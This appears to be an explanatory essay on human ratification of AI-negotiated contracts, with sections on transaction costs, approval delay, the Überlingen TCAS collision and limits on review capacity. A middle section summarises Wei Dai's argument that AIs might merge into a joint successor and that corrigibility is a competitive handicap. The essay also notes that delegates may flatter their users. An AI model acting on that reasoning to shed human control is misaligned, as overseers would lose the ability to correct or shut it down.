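# Human ratification of agreements made by AI systems as a limit on machine-speed coordination

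## AI-made agreements and human ratification

AI systems have begun to search for trading partners, negotiate terms and draft contracts for people and companies, though imperfectly. Human ratification is the requirement that a person accept or refuse the terms before they bind anyone. It keeps people in charge of what they agree to, but it also slows down a very fast process, because the AI systems must wait for a person to decide.

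Suppose a maker of commercial refrigerators and a supplier use AI systems to negotiate a contract for the coming year's compressors. The two systems trade offers on forty terms, including price, volume, delivery dates, penalties for lateness, the length of the warranty, and who pays if the price of copper rises. After ten minutes they have a complete contract that each system rates as better than no deal. The draft then waits two days for both companies to sign, because the refrigerator maker's head of purchasing is at a trade fair and the supplier's finance director wants to reread the copper clause.

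The refrigerator maker is a *principal*, a person or organisation that an AI system negotiates for and that bears the result. If the principal is a company, a person with the authority to sign decides for it. The system that negotiates for a principal is an *AI delegate*, whether or not it can close the deal itself. *Ratification* is the principal's decision to accept or refuse the terms the delegates have negotiated, which are binding only if the principal accepts them. The two days between the end of the talks and the signatures are the *approval delay*. The *coordination gain* is the value the parties get from agreements that, without AI, they would have reached later, less well, or not at all. Much of the interest in AI-made agreements depends on how much of that gain remains if every agreement has to wait for a person.

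People can also control AI systems in other ways, which take different amounts of time. With authorisation in advance, the principal decides before any terms exist. For example, the head of purchasing might tell the delegate to sign anything below €60 a unit with delivery inside six weeks. Such limits form a *mandate*, within which the delegate can bind the firm at once. But she has approved a range of contracts, and she may dislike the one the delegate signs. At ratification she sees the actual forty terms and can object to a combination that nobody thought to rule out.

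Consultation takes place during the negotiation. The AI delegate might ask the person it represents whether a longer warranty is worth an extra euro per unit. Her answer guides the negotiation but binds no one, and she can still refuse the finished contract. General oversight applies to the AI system rather than to any one deal. An engineer who reads the delegate's logs, retrains it or switches it off has power over what it does next, but any contract it has already signed with authority stays in force.

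In the law of agency, "ratification" means that a principal adopts an act after an agent has claimed, without authority, to bind her. The act then generally counts as if she had authorised it from the start. This is close to the reverse of ratifying an AI delegate's deal, where the delegate does not claim to bind its principal and both sides know that the terms are only a proposal. Treaty practice is a closer parallel, because diplomats often sign a text that binds their state only after the state has ratified it. Ratification in the agency-law sense could still arise with AI delegates, for instance if one exceeds its mandate and the firm accepts the goods anyway.

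### Coase and the cost of making a deal

The economic case for AI-made agreements goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the cost of using markets explains much of why firms exist. These *transaction costs* come from learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side performs. When they are high, a company makes its own compressors instead of buying them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in their chapter *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could come to do these tasks at very low marginal cost, which would shift the line between what firms make and what they buy.

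Coase's other well-known idea concerns people who harm each other without meaning to. Suppose a bakery gains £30 a week from a delivery at four in the morning, and the delivery costs the neighbour upstairs £20 a week in lost sleep. If the bakery pays the neighbour between £20 and £30, both are better off, and the deal creates £10 a week of value. But if arranging and policing the deal costs £15 a week, they won't make it, and the council settles the matter with a rule that fits neither of them well. If that cost falls to £1, the deal is worth making and leaves them £9 a week better off in total.

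Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* bases a political programme on that last step. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could lower the transaction costs of such deals so far that bargaining would replace many bans and regulations. He acknowledges that Coase treated a world without transaction costs as a theoretical benchmark. But the programme does not account for the principal's own attention. Reading a draft and deciding on it is also a transaction cost, and it does not fall just because the draft arrives sooner.

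### The stages of an agreement

Dividing an agreement into stages is useful because AI adds something different at each one and a person's decision falls in the middle. The stages are finding partners, eliciting preferences, bargaining, drafting, approval, commitment, monitoring and renegotiation. Real negotiations move back and forth between them.

The claims for AI are easiest to believe when it comes to *finding partners*. Shahidi and colleagues take product search as their standard case: an agent can request many quotes in parallel and compare thousands of options where a person would sample a few. This gain comes before the approval step, and part of it remains even if approval is refused, since a head of purchasing who rejects the draft agreement still has the list of suppliers. But if software can send out tailored job applications very cheaply, employers receive far more of them and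 may find it harder to pick the right candidate. Having to approve each application would slow applicants down, which might do some good in that market.

*Eliciting preferences* means finding out what the principal wants. According to Shahidi and colleagues, this can fail because the principal cannot state everything she cares about or because the agent misreads what she does state. The difficulty depends heavily on the kind of deal. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while someone buying one may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the age of the building and many other things. Here too, AI systems can help before the principal approves a deal, both by taking in preferences as ordinary language and by inferring them, as when a house-hunting assistant notices that its user keeps choosing places with large windows near parks.

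Standard economic models of *bargaining* assume that both sides are impatient, but an AI agent's scarce resource is computing power rather than time. It can therefore start earlier, run many negotiations at once and keep each of them going longer. Shahidi and colleagues imagine agents that begin haggling in January 2026 over holiday rentals for the summer of 2027. The agents reach better terms before approval, but if the principal says no, the only thing of value left is some knowledge of what the other side would accept.

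*Drafting* turns the bargain into something the parties can carry out. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the example of a small clinic that wants to share medical data without exposing patients. Today that takes custom legal agreements and specialist cryptography, which a large pharmaceutical company can afford but a small clinic cannot. The thesis describes how AI agents could set up the arrangement in seconds instead of days. The lower cost would help the clinic even if someone there had to read the arrangement before it ran, but the speed would help only if nobody had to.

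AI can shorten the reading at the *approval* stage itself. A delegate can summarise the forty terms, mark the unusual ones and explain what it gave up to get a lower price. ARIA lists a "report" among the four components of an agent that contracts for its user, and describes its output as a "succinct convincing statement". The report is based on a record of what the agents have already executed, so it explains their actions afterwards rather than requesting permission. A statement can also be convincing but wrong, and relying on it would make a ratifier faster but no more careful.

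*Commitment* is the moment when the parties become bound, and its gain arises after approval unless the delegates can bind their principals themselves. Some of the proposed tools are cryptographic: an agent could verifiably restrict its own future actions so that the other side need not take a promise on trust. ARIA funded an exploratory project on this, in which Marro, in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, describes studying whether language-model agents that do not trust each other can design, negotiate and then follow the rules of their own interaction. Krier relies on automated escrow and reputation systems, with the courts behind them. (A pending human approval also affects how far the other side can rely on an offer.)

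*Monitoring* comes after approval and needs no further decision from the principal unless something goes wrong. The refrigerator maker's delegate can check every delivery against the schedule and calculate the penalty for a late one. ARIA describes a more ambitious case, in which a borrower shows a lender her financial history and receives cryptographic proof that the lender has deleted it. Ratification barely slows this stage, because one signature can cover a year of checking.

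Renegotiation is different because every change of terms is a new agreement. Krier wants noise limits, kerb space and electricity rates to adjust as new bids arrive, and compares the result to a thermostat. If a price were renegotiated every hour, each party would have to ratify 8,760 agreements a year. No one would do that, so continuous repricing works only for people who have approved the range of prices beforehand.

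### What the proponents assume about sign-off

The writers who expect most from AI coordination seldom discuss deal-by-deal approval directly. Their examples show what they take for granted.

Wei Dai's version goes furthest, because the AIs could merge and leave no separate agreements for anyone to approve. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AIs to companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce their deals, and they miss some deals because one side knows something that the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when people inside an organisation pursue ends other than its own. Dai suggested that AIs might find merging much more attractive than trading.

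Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, drew out the consequences. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent values it. If one AI has the function U₁ and another has U₂, they might jointly build a successor that maximises

wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1 and settles how much each side's aims count. They would then hand their resources to the successor. Two AIs that had done this would have no need of laws to keep the peace between them. Dai also drew a conclusion about safety. A *corrigible* AI is one that lets humans shut it down or change how it works, and such an AI could seemingly not merge with another that lacks this property or has it in a different form. If coordination brings a competitive advantage, human control is then a handicap.

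Commenters on the post doubted several of the steps. They objected that advanced AIs might have no explicit utility function to combine, or might encode one so deep in a neural network that nobody could isolate it. Breaking a promise might also be easier for an AI, because software that can copy itself anywhere is harder to punish than a person. Someone would still have to settle the weight w, and bargaining over how to divide a gain is hard for anyone. A later post, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, raised a similar doubt about transparency, comparing the expectation that AIs will cooperate by reading each other's source code to expecting humans to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans.

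An example from the discussion also shows why a bargain is worth little without enforcement. Everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A winning on nine of the ten faces. But if nothing holds A to the result, A attacks anyway after losing the roll, and B's chance of being conquered rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B would be foolish to accept the die. AIs that could hold each other to such a bargain would save both sides the war, and this gain would come more from commitment than from fast negotiation.

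The doubts are a strong objection to merging as a description of present systems, since the language models behind current delegates have no explicit utility functions to average. They are a weaker objection to the broader claim. The fallback reply in the discussion was that designers can search a much wider range of possible minds than evolution did, will find some that coordinate better than people do, and will have a commercial reason to choose them. One commenter answered that free-riding on other people's cooperation can be even more profitable. Either way, Dai's argument about corrigibility concerns the continuing power to shut down or alter a system. A person could in principle ratify a merger once, with full knowledge of it, but could not ratify the merged system's choices one by one and still expect the savings that made the merger attractive.

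Krier describes agents that each act as a "fiduciary extension" of one person and make deals in a split second, based on learned preferences. For example, a delivery lorry's agent sees that a street where an asthmatic child lives charges for diesel fumes. Suppose forty households ask five pence each, £2 in all, and a detour would cost the haulier £3. The agent pays and the lorry drives through, without any resident taking part in the decision. Requiring ratification would make this impractical, because the lorry would have to wait at the corner while forty people responded on their phones.

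Human ratification would hardly hinder the deals in other examples from the same essay. When a developer wants to put up an ugly building, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The homeowners have authorised the deal in advance, but construction takes so long that they could also vote on the final offer, and a week's wait would make little difference to anyone. Krier treats the lorry and the building as instances of one mechanism. The bargaining does work the same way in both, but asking people to ratify the result is impractical for the lorry, whereas it is easy for the building.

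Krier leaves several questions open, including how far an agent should defer to its user, and remarks that few of them have a single right answer and that markets have good incentives to work on them. This is partly right, since people will drop an agent that visibly fails them. But a household that receives five pence when it would have wanted fifty may never find out, and competition between providers does not correct mistakes that no customer notices.

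ARIA is more explicit about wanting tools to work without people. It counts tools that run without "regular human intervention" as a sign of success, because it thinks ordinary users will otherwise be unable to benefit from them. Its thesis borrows Krier's pollution fee and sets it at £0.02, an amount over which nobody today would draft a contract. Nobody would ratify one either, because at £12 an hour, six seconds of a resident's attention costs as much as the fee. ARIA is serious enough about the aim to have backed the programme with nearly £50 million, but the thesis describes what the agency hopes to build and is not evidence that the tools work.

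Shahidi and colleagues take a middle position. They distinguish agents that carry out a task entirely on the user's behalf, including negotiating contracts, from agents that only advise. With an advisory agent, the human still closes the deal, so something like ratification is built in. An agent that acts on the user's behalf must learn when to act alone and when to defer to the user, which they call a problem of meta-rationality. They expect agents first to help people with particular tasks and then to replace them in those tasks, while people shift their effort towards judgement, oversight and relationships. They do not say whether that oversight would include approving each contract.

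Their evidence is weaker than their forecast, as they partly concede when they call the net effect on welfare an empirical question. They cite one study in which job seekers did better after an interview with an AI than with a human, and another in which algorithmic help with applications increased hiring. Interviewing and writing applications both come before anyone accepts an offer, so AI could still help with them if a human had to approve the final agreement. The studies therefore don't measure what removing that approval would add.

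Designers can also build the principal's decision into the tool. In one such design, the delegate reads the principal's documents and asks about whatever it is unsure of. It then negotiates through a neutral mediating system, which can receive each side's private information without passing it on. If the delegate cannot confidently predict the principal's view on an important question, it asks. At the end, it returns with a proposal and an analysis of what getting more would require. This arrangement rules out split-second deals but keeps most of what AI adds to search, bargaining and drafting. It also suits current delegates, which may flatter their users instead of serving them and are not secure enough for high-stakes talks.

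These differences stem from a disagreement about whether a good enough model of a person's preferences can stand in for that person's decision. Krier's lorry example relies on the assumption that it can, at least for small sums, whereas a tool that returns with a proposal does not.

### What ratification is for

Ratification serves four purposes: to catch errors, give consent, teach the delegate and establish who is responsible. A form of approval can serve one of these purposes well but fail at another.

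The most obvious purpose of ratification is to catch errors. Even a very good delegate makes mistakes in long contracts. If it handles each of the forty terms correctly with probability 0.99, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole contract is right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent, so about one contract in three would contain a mistake. Most of these mistakes would be trivial, but a delegate might, for example, trade away six months of warranty for a lower price because nobody told it that last year's compressors kept failing in month twenty. The other side can also cause errors, and Shahidi and colleagues expect it to have growing incentives to exploit an agent's decision rules. A human reader catches these errors only if she reads carefully and knows the business. Approval without enough scrutiny to catch a bad agreement is *nominal approval*, and it is almost useless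 for catching errors.

A person could reasonably object to a contract she had not consented to, even if her AI delegate had correctly predicted that she would accept it. The objection is stronger when the prediction depends on choices that someone else made in building the model. For example, people often demand far more to give up something they own than they would pay to acquire it, and Krier leaves open whether agents should correct for this or represent it faithfully. The two settings would produce different prices for the same house, but a homeowner who sees the final price can accept or refuse it under either setting.

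The reply is that people can consent once, in general terms, to what a delegate will do, much as they already accept standard conditions they never read. This seems reasonable for a five-pence fee, but it is less persuasive for a house or a job, where people commonly want to approve the specific agreement.

Ratification also helps the delegate learn what its principal wants, and sometimes helps the principal learn it too. People discover some of their preferences only when they see a concrete proposal they dislike. The head of purchasing may never have thought about who bears the risk of copper prices until she sees a clause that puts it on her firm. Once she has struck it out, the delegate can treat such clauses differently. The delegate learns most from refusals. If she accepts nineteen contracts in twenty, an acceptance carries about 0.07 bits of information and a refusal about 4.3, even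 before she gives a reason. A delegate can also learn from consultation and later complaints, but ratification lets it learn before a bad contract becomes binding.

Human ratification also affects who is held responsible when an agreement goes wrong. Shahidi and colleagues describe the law on this as contested. Liability might rest with the person who delegated the final decision to the AI system, with a person who acted on its output, or with the firm that developed or deployed it, regardless of fault. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability shifts some responsibility to makers by extending liability for defective products to software and its updates. A signature does not fully settle who is liable, but it identifies a person who had the terms in front of her and could have refused them, even if she never read them. A company could therefore keep human sign-off for legal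 protection long after it had stopped catching mistakes, and the person who signed would be blamed for terms she had no real chance to judge.

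## What waiting for a person costs

Even a ratifier who never misses a bad clause takes time to read a contract, and she may be away when it arrives. To isolate the effect of this delay, we assume that every principal reviews perfectly and that ratification has no other drawback.

### The limit on speed-up

Suppose the refrigerator maker and its supplier would need 20 eight-hour working days to negotiate the compressor contract without AI, and 2 more to approve it. If AI delegates cut the negotiation to ten minutes, the whole process takes just over 2 days instead of 22. The negotiation is 960 times faster, but the whole process is only about 11 times faster. Cutting the negotiation to one second would barely shorten the process further, because approval would still take two days.

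In general, let N be the time people take to negotiate, A the approval delay, and k the factor by which AI speeds up the negotiation. The speed-up of the whole process is

S = (N + A) / (N/k + A).

As k grows, N/k shrinks towards zero and S approaches (N + A)/A, the original total time divided by the length of the step that stays the same. With N = 20 and A = 2, S can never exceed 11.

Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967) was responding to claims that computers could become much faster only by connecting many processors. He observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary computing work managed data and apparently had to run one after another. A machine built for a single purpose might halve that share, but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Managing data would alone limit such a machine to between five and seven times the speed of sequential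 processing. Amdahl concluded that effort on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

The same advice applies to the compressor contract. If engineers halve the negotiation from ten minutes to five, the speed-up rises from 10.89 to 10.94. If the head of purchasing halves the approval from two days to one, the speed-up rises to about 21.6.

The number of approvals matters just as much. Suppose purchasing, finance, legal, the technical department and the managing director must approve the draft in turn, each taking two days. Approval then takes ten days, and the process is only about 2.2 times faster than the original 22 days. If the firm's human-made contracts already went through all five desks, the original process would have taken 30 days, and AI would make it three times faster. If all five people read the draft at the same time, approval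 takes two days and the process is 11 times faster than the original 22 days. If a single person approves it within two working hours, the process is about 81 times faster. The delegates' speed then starts to matter again, since an instant negotiation would make the process 88 times faster.

One objection to Amdahl's law is that it assumes a fixed amount of work. Justin Rattner of Intel, in a note to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, pointed out that larger problems can make the sequential part negligible, and many processors then become very efficient. The delegates could likewise negotiate a larger contract than the one with forty terms, covering three years of supply for six factories, and ask for one signature. When the two days consist mostly of waiting for someone to come back from a trade fair, the larger contract adds little delay. The delegates can also prepare other deals while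 the first one waits, although a person can examine only so many of them. But none of this brings any single agreement into force sooner.

### What speed is worth

Eleven times faster may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on how quickly the deal loses value. A simple way to describe this is with a half-life. If a deal is worth V₀ when the negotiation ends and its value halves every h days, then after a wait of t days it is worth

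V(t) = V₀ × 2^(−t/h).

After a two-day wait, a deal with a half-life of 30 days keeps about 95 per cent of its value. With a half-life of one day it keeps 25 per cent, and with a half-life of one hour it keeps almost nothing.

The formula also gives the share of the coordination gain that survives ratification. Twenty-two working days are about a calendar month, so if the half-life is 30 days, a contract negotiated by people keeps about half its value. A contract negotiated by AI delegates would keep nearly all its value without ratification and keeps 95 per cent with it, so ratification preserves about nine-tenths of what the delegates' speed adds. If the half-life is one day, people negotiating without AI would get almost nothing from the deal. Ratification then loses three-quarters of the gain, but the parties could not have had the remaining quarter without AI.

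As a rule of thumb, an agreement loses a tenth of its value when the wait lasts about 15 per cent of its half-life. The table applies this to several kinds of agreement. The half-lives are guesses that give only the order of magnitude.

| Agreement | Assumed half-life | Value left after two days | Value left after two hours | Wait that costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on tariffs or fishing | 10 years | over 99.9% | nearly all | 18 months |
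| A year's supply of compressors | 30 days | 95% | 99.8% | 4.6 days |
| Spare space on a lorry leaving this week | 1 day | 25% | 94% | 3.6 hours |
| Cover for a shortfall on the power grid | 5 minutes | almost nothing | almost nothing | 46 seconds |
| A dealer's quoted price for a share | 1 second | almost nothing | almost nothing | 0.15 seconds |

Treaties lose so little from an extra day that speed is no reason to stop ratifying them. Their approval takes much longer than two days, however. States negotiated the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982, and it entered into force only in 1994. Even an instant negotiation would have shortened the process only from 21 years to 12, making it 1.75 times as fast. Part of those 12 years reflected a real dispute over seabed mining rather than idle time. Some agreements between states are much more urgent. A ceasefire that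 waits two days for signatures may come too late for many people.

*Procurement* deals differ in how long they can wait for approval. A buyer can usually spend a few days on an annual supply contract, but spare space on a lorry is worthless once the lorry has left. Faster approval helps most here. Cutting the wait from two days to two hours raises the surviving share of the value from 25 to 94 per cent, and the person still sees the actual terms.

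Waiting for a person to approve each agreement is too slow for *electricity balancing*, the constant adjustment that keeps the power entering a grid equal to the power leaving it. If a wind farm suddenly produces less than forecast, a battery owner who agrees to cover the gap must act within seconds or minutes. People can, however, settle prices and conditions beforehand.

In securities trading, the loss from waiting for a person ranges from large to small. A dealer's quote can go out of date in a fraction of a second, about as long as a person needs to notice a signal and press a button. A pension fund that plans to hold a share for twenty years loses little by waiting until tomorrow to decide.

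The half-life is a simplification because value does not always fade smoothly. A tender that closes at noon on Friday keeps its full value until that deadline, then loses all of it. Other deals pay out steadily once they begin, so the parties lose only the days they wait. If a contract would save the refrigerator maker €1,000 a day for a year and a later start doesn't extend it, two days of approval cost €2,000 out of €365,000, or about half a per cent. In these cases the dates in the contract are a better guide than a half-life.

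### Absolute loss and losing to a rival

Part of what a slow party loses may go to someone else. Suppose a bankrupt bakery is selling an oven, and two other bakeries would each gain £10,000 by buying it at the asking price. One buyer's AI delegate can sign at once, while the other's must wait two days for the owner. The slower buyer loses the £10,000, but the faster one gains it, so the loss is relative. If the oven stood in a building due for demolition tomorrow and both buyers had to wait two days, nobody would get it, and the loss would be absolute.

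To tell the two apart, one can ask whether the value would still disappear if everyone waited equally long. A shortfall on the power grid would still cause a blackout, whoever was supposed to cover it. Much of the value in share trading would remain. If every dealer had to wait one more second, the fastest would lose most of their advantage and prices would respond to news slightly later, but companies could still raise money and pension funds could still buy shares.

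An absolute loss is therefore a reason for society to shorten or remove an approval, while a relative loss, which looks the same to the waiting firm, is a reason for that firm to remove the approval before its rivals do. Removing it for that reason can leave everyone with less control and little extra value.

### Two aircraft and one agreement

In aircraft collision avoidance, machines reach an agreement in seconds and people decide whether to carry it out, and a delay can kill everyone on board. Airliners carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, predicts how close they will come and recalculates the time until their closest approach every second. At cruising height, pilots hear a first warning when about 48 seconds remain. At about 35 seconds, the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one tells its crew to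 climb and the other tells its crew to descend. Neither system could choose safely alone, because two aircraft that both descend may still collide.

The pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If we ignore the time an aircraft needs to build up that rate, two crews who respond after five seconds move 1,500 feet apart in the remaining thirty. Each further second that both crews delay reduces that separation by 50 feet, so if they take twenty seconds to respond, they move only 750 feet apart.

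On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels approached each other at 36,000 feet and collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators (BFU), found that one controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft and a delayed flight to Friedrichshafen from two workstations. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice the management had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode that lacked the visual conflict alarm, and the main telephone lines were off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich.

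Both crews heard the first TCAS warning 50 seconds before impact. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller, who had only just noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They had started descending when TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's captain complied. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duty on the flight pointed out the instruction to climb, and the instructor who commanded the flight replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his order, then turned back to the Friedrichshafen flight, believing he had solved the problem. He did not hear the Boeing's crew report their own descent 13 seconds before the collision. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

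A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, showed that the original TCAS instructions would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. According to the BFU, the controller's order would also have averted the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The danger arose because one crew followed the instructions coordinated between the TCAS units while the other followed the controller's conflicting order.

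The rules at the time effectively allowed each crew to accept or refuse the agreement. International guidance was that pilots should avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction, but it reserved their "best judgement and full authority" over how to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's operations manual forbade manoeuvres opposite to TCAS, yet elsewhere named air traffic control as the primary means of avoiding collisions. BFU counted these contradictions among the causes of the accident, along with the staffing in Zurich. It accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but found he had "no better basis for his decision" than TCAS could give him. In that case, even a perfect reviewer would have added only delay.

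A controller could still have prevented the conflict by ordering a descent about a minute earlier. The aircraft would have kept their required distance, and TCAS would never have issued instructions. Human control works well in aviation when people have minutes to act, and the automatic system is there for the last half-minute.

### From a duty to follow to the autopilot

In October 2002, three months after the accident, BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and national authorities later gave TCAS precedence over controllers, according to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023). Under guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, crews should respond to TCAS immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The exception matters because a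 pilot may have information that TCAS lacks. For example, TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

Pilots did not reliably follow TCAS instructions, despite their duty to do so. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* used radar data from nine million flight hours and classed only 38 per cent of instructions as followed. The share was markedly higher twelve seconds after the instruction, which suggests that many crews were slow rather than unwilling. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of controllers' associations (IFATCA), adds that 34 per cent of the instructions led to a manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a Eurocontrol study of April 2021 in which pilots responded correctly in 58.7 per cent of cases, but in only 33.7 per cent when the instruction was to climb or descend. These figures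 differ, but all are low for a system that depends on both crews responding.

They do not show how many collisions the poor responses would have caused. FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol called its study "not well placed" to determine directly whether safety had suffered, though Eurocontrol assumed that a wrong response might fail to prevent a collision.

By the time of the April 2021 study, Airbus had long offered a function that removes the pilots' delay. It published an article on the function in February 2009 and has installed it on every A330 produced since April 2012. The first TCAS warning arms the function, and when the instruction to climb or descend arrives, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre while the crew watch. They can take over at any time. The pilots' federation, IFALPA, asked for this option in *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)*, which said that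 any automatic system should work through the autopilot or by hand. The crew therefore no longer have to approve the manoeuvre, which goes ahead unless they object.

Most crews accept the arrangement. In an analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350 and A380 aircraft, Airbus found that crews left the autopilot on in 91 per cent of the cases in which TCAS issued an instruction. That is a manufacturer's figure for its own product, and it measures crews' trust rather than safety. In independent simulations, SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, found significant safety benefits from automatic responses, regardless of what share of aircraft had the equipment or how well other pilots complied. Adoption has been slow. According to Airbus, shortly before May 2022 only slightly more than 30 per cent of A320-family and A330 aircraft in service had the function active, although many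 of the others needed no new equipment.

### How far the aviation case carries

Collision avoidance supports removing human approval where a decision must come within seconds, the person has no better information than the machine, and it is dangerous for one party to comply if the other refuses. In those conditions, a careful human decision can be worse than none. But the case is unusual in several ways.

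One difference is that TCAS has a narrow goal. It has to keep two aircraft apart, and engineers can measure its success in feet. A delegate negotiating the compressor contract could be just as fast and still be wrong about what the head of purchasing wants.

The two crews also both want to avoid a collision, and it hardly matters to them who climbs and who descends, so the systems can agree without bargaining. A buyer and a supplier both want a deal, but every euro off the price benefits the buyer at the supplier's expense. If a delegate concedes too much, its principal bears the loss, and the other side has no reason to point out the mistake.

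Finally, TCAS follows fixed rules and had years of testing behind it, yet at Überlingen it did not reverse its instructions when both aircraft descended, because they had stayed too close in height to meet its conditions for a reversal. Investigators ran the same encounter through a modification that engineers had developed before the accident, and BFU reports that it would have produced a reversal and enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed the new instruction. Nobody can replay a negotiation between two language models with the same confidence, because a small change in wording may lead them to a different contract.

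Of the four kinds of agreement, electricity balancing is the closest to the aviation case. Its goal is narrow and measurable, everyone on the grid wants to avoid a blackout, and waiting for a person would destroy the value of the deal. The parties still disagree about the price, but they can settle that in advance. Share trading is just as fast, but its parties have opposed interests, and much of what a slower trader loses goes to a faster one. Speed alone is therefore a much weaker reason to remove the person from share trading.

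## How many agreements a person can examine

*Review capacity* is the number of agreements a principal can examine properly in a given time. A head of purchasing who decides on each contract within two hours can still fall behind if her AI delegate sends her a dozen a day. If the firm adds a colleague with the same authority, its review capacity doubles, but each contract still takes as long to read.

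### A queue in front of one reviewer

Suppose she sets aside 30 minutes a day for approvals and needs 3 minutes on average for each deal, so that her capacity is ten deals a day. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, assumes that deals arrive at random and independently of each other. One person reviews them in order of arrival, and her review times vary, with many short ones and a few long ones. The model also spreads her 30 minutes evenly over the day, and no offer expires while it waits. If λ deals arrive each day and she can review μ, the average time from a deal's arrival to her decision is

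W = 1/(μ − λ) days,

provided that λ is smaller than μ.

| Deals arriving per day | Share of her review time in use | Average wait for a decision | Average number of undecided deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 12 | over 100% | no stable average | grows by 2 a day |

At nine deals a day she has more time than she needs, but the average deal still waits a whole day because deals arrive in clusters and she can't save spare time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. At twelve a day the backlog keeps growing, reaching 44 undecided deals after a month of 22 working days. Under Krier's hourly repricing, she would receive 24 deals a day for a single price.

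The wait also depends on how much the review times differ from each other. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue &amp; AI*, use a more general formula to study people who check AI output. In their model, the average time before a review begins is

W_q = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m,

where ρ is the share of review time in use, m is the average review time, and c² measures how widely review times vary around that average. With nine arrivals a day and exactly three minutes for every deal, c² is 0 and a deal waits 0.45 days before she opens it. Now suppose that nine deals in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 21. The average is still three minutes, but c² is 4 and the wait rises to 2.25 days.

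AI assistance could easily produce this second pattern. Most drafts would need only a quick check, but occasionally the reviewer would miss a bad one and later have to resolve a long dispute over it. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, AI cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, yet tasks still wait longer than they would without AI unless the team is already busy about three-quarters of the time. The calculation uses assumed numbers, not measurements, but it is a good reason not to judge a delegate by average review time alone.

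A second reviewer solves the capacity problem for a while. With twelve deals a day and two people who can each review ten, the average wait falls to about 0.16 days. Each deal still takes three minutes to read, however many people the firm hires. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses the same kind of queue to argue that a firm deciding which cases go to a person must also decide how many people will be available to take them. If the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action, the framework treats the action as refused. For an agreement, the equivalent limit is the time until the offer lapses.

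A firm that hires reviewers can keep up only if their number grows as fast as the number of agreements. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in fields where errors have very serious consequences, includes a proof that if review time is fixed and demand grows at a steady rate, the backlog stays bounded only if the reviewed share falls towards zero. If the refrigerator maker's deals doubled every year from ten a day, they would reach 320 a day after five years, and the head of purchasing could examine about 3 per cent of them. A private person is worse off than a firm, because anyone she paid to read her contracts would be another delegate, and she would not have consented to the terms herself.

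### How much a person can take in

Three minutes is very little time to examine a contract with forty terms. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements of human performance from most of a century and concludes that people act on about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. A champion who memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits a second. The paper's estimates are higher for listening to English (about 13 bits a second) and reading it (28 to 45).

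If the compressor contract has 6,000 words of five characters each, it contains roughly 30,000 bits. At the reading rates in Zheng and Meister's table, the head of purchasing needs 11 to 18 minutes to read it once. In three minutes she can read 1,000 to 1,600 words. Colleagues could divide the contract, with finance reading the copper clause and legal reading the warranty, but then nobody would notice that the two clauses together leave the firm exposed.

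The estimate has a narrow meaning. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a commentary on brain-computer interfaces, explains it as the amount of uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second. Pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key harder does not. By this measure, a decision to accept or refuse a contract carries at most one bit, whether or not the decision is good. The tasks Zheng and Meister reviewed also have clear criteria for a correct result, whereas the right decision about a contract can depend on the buyer.

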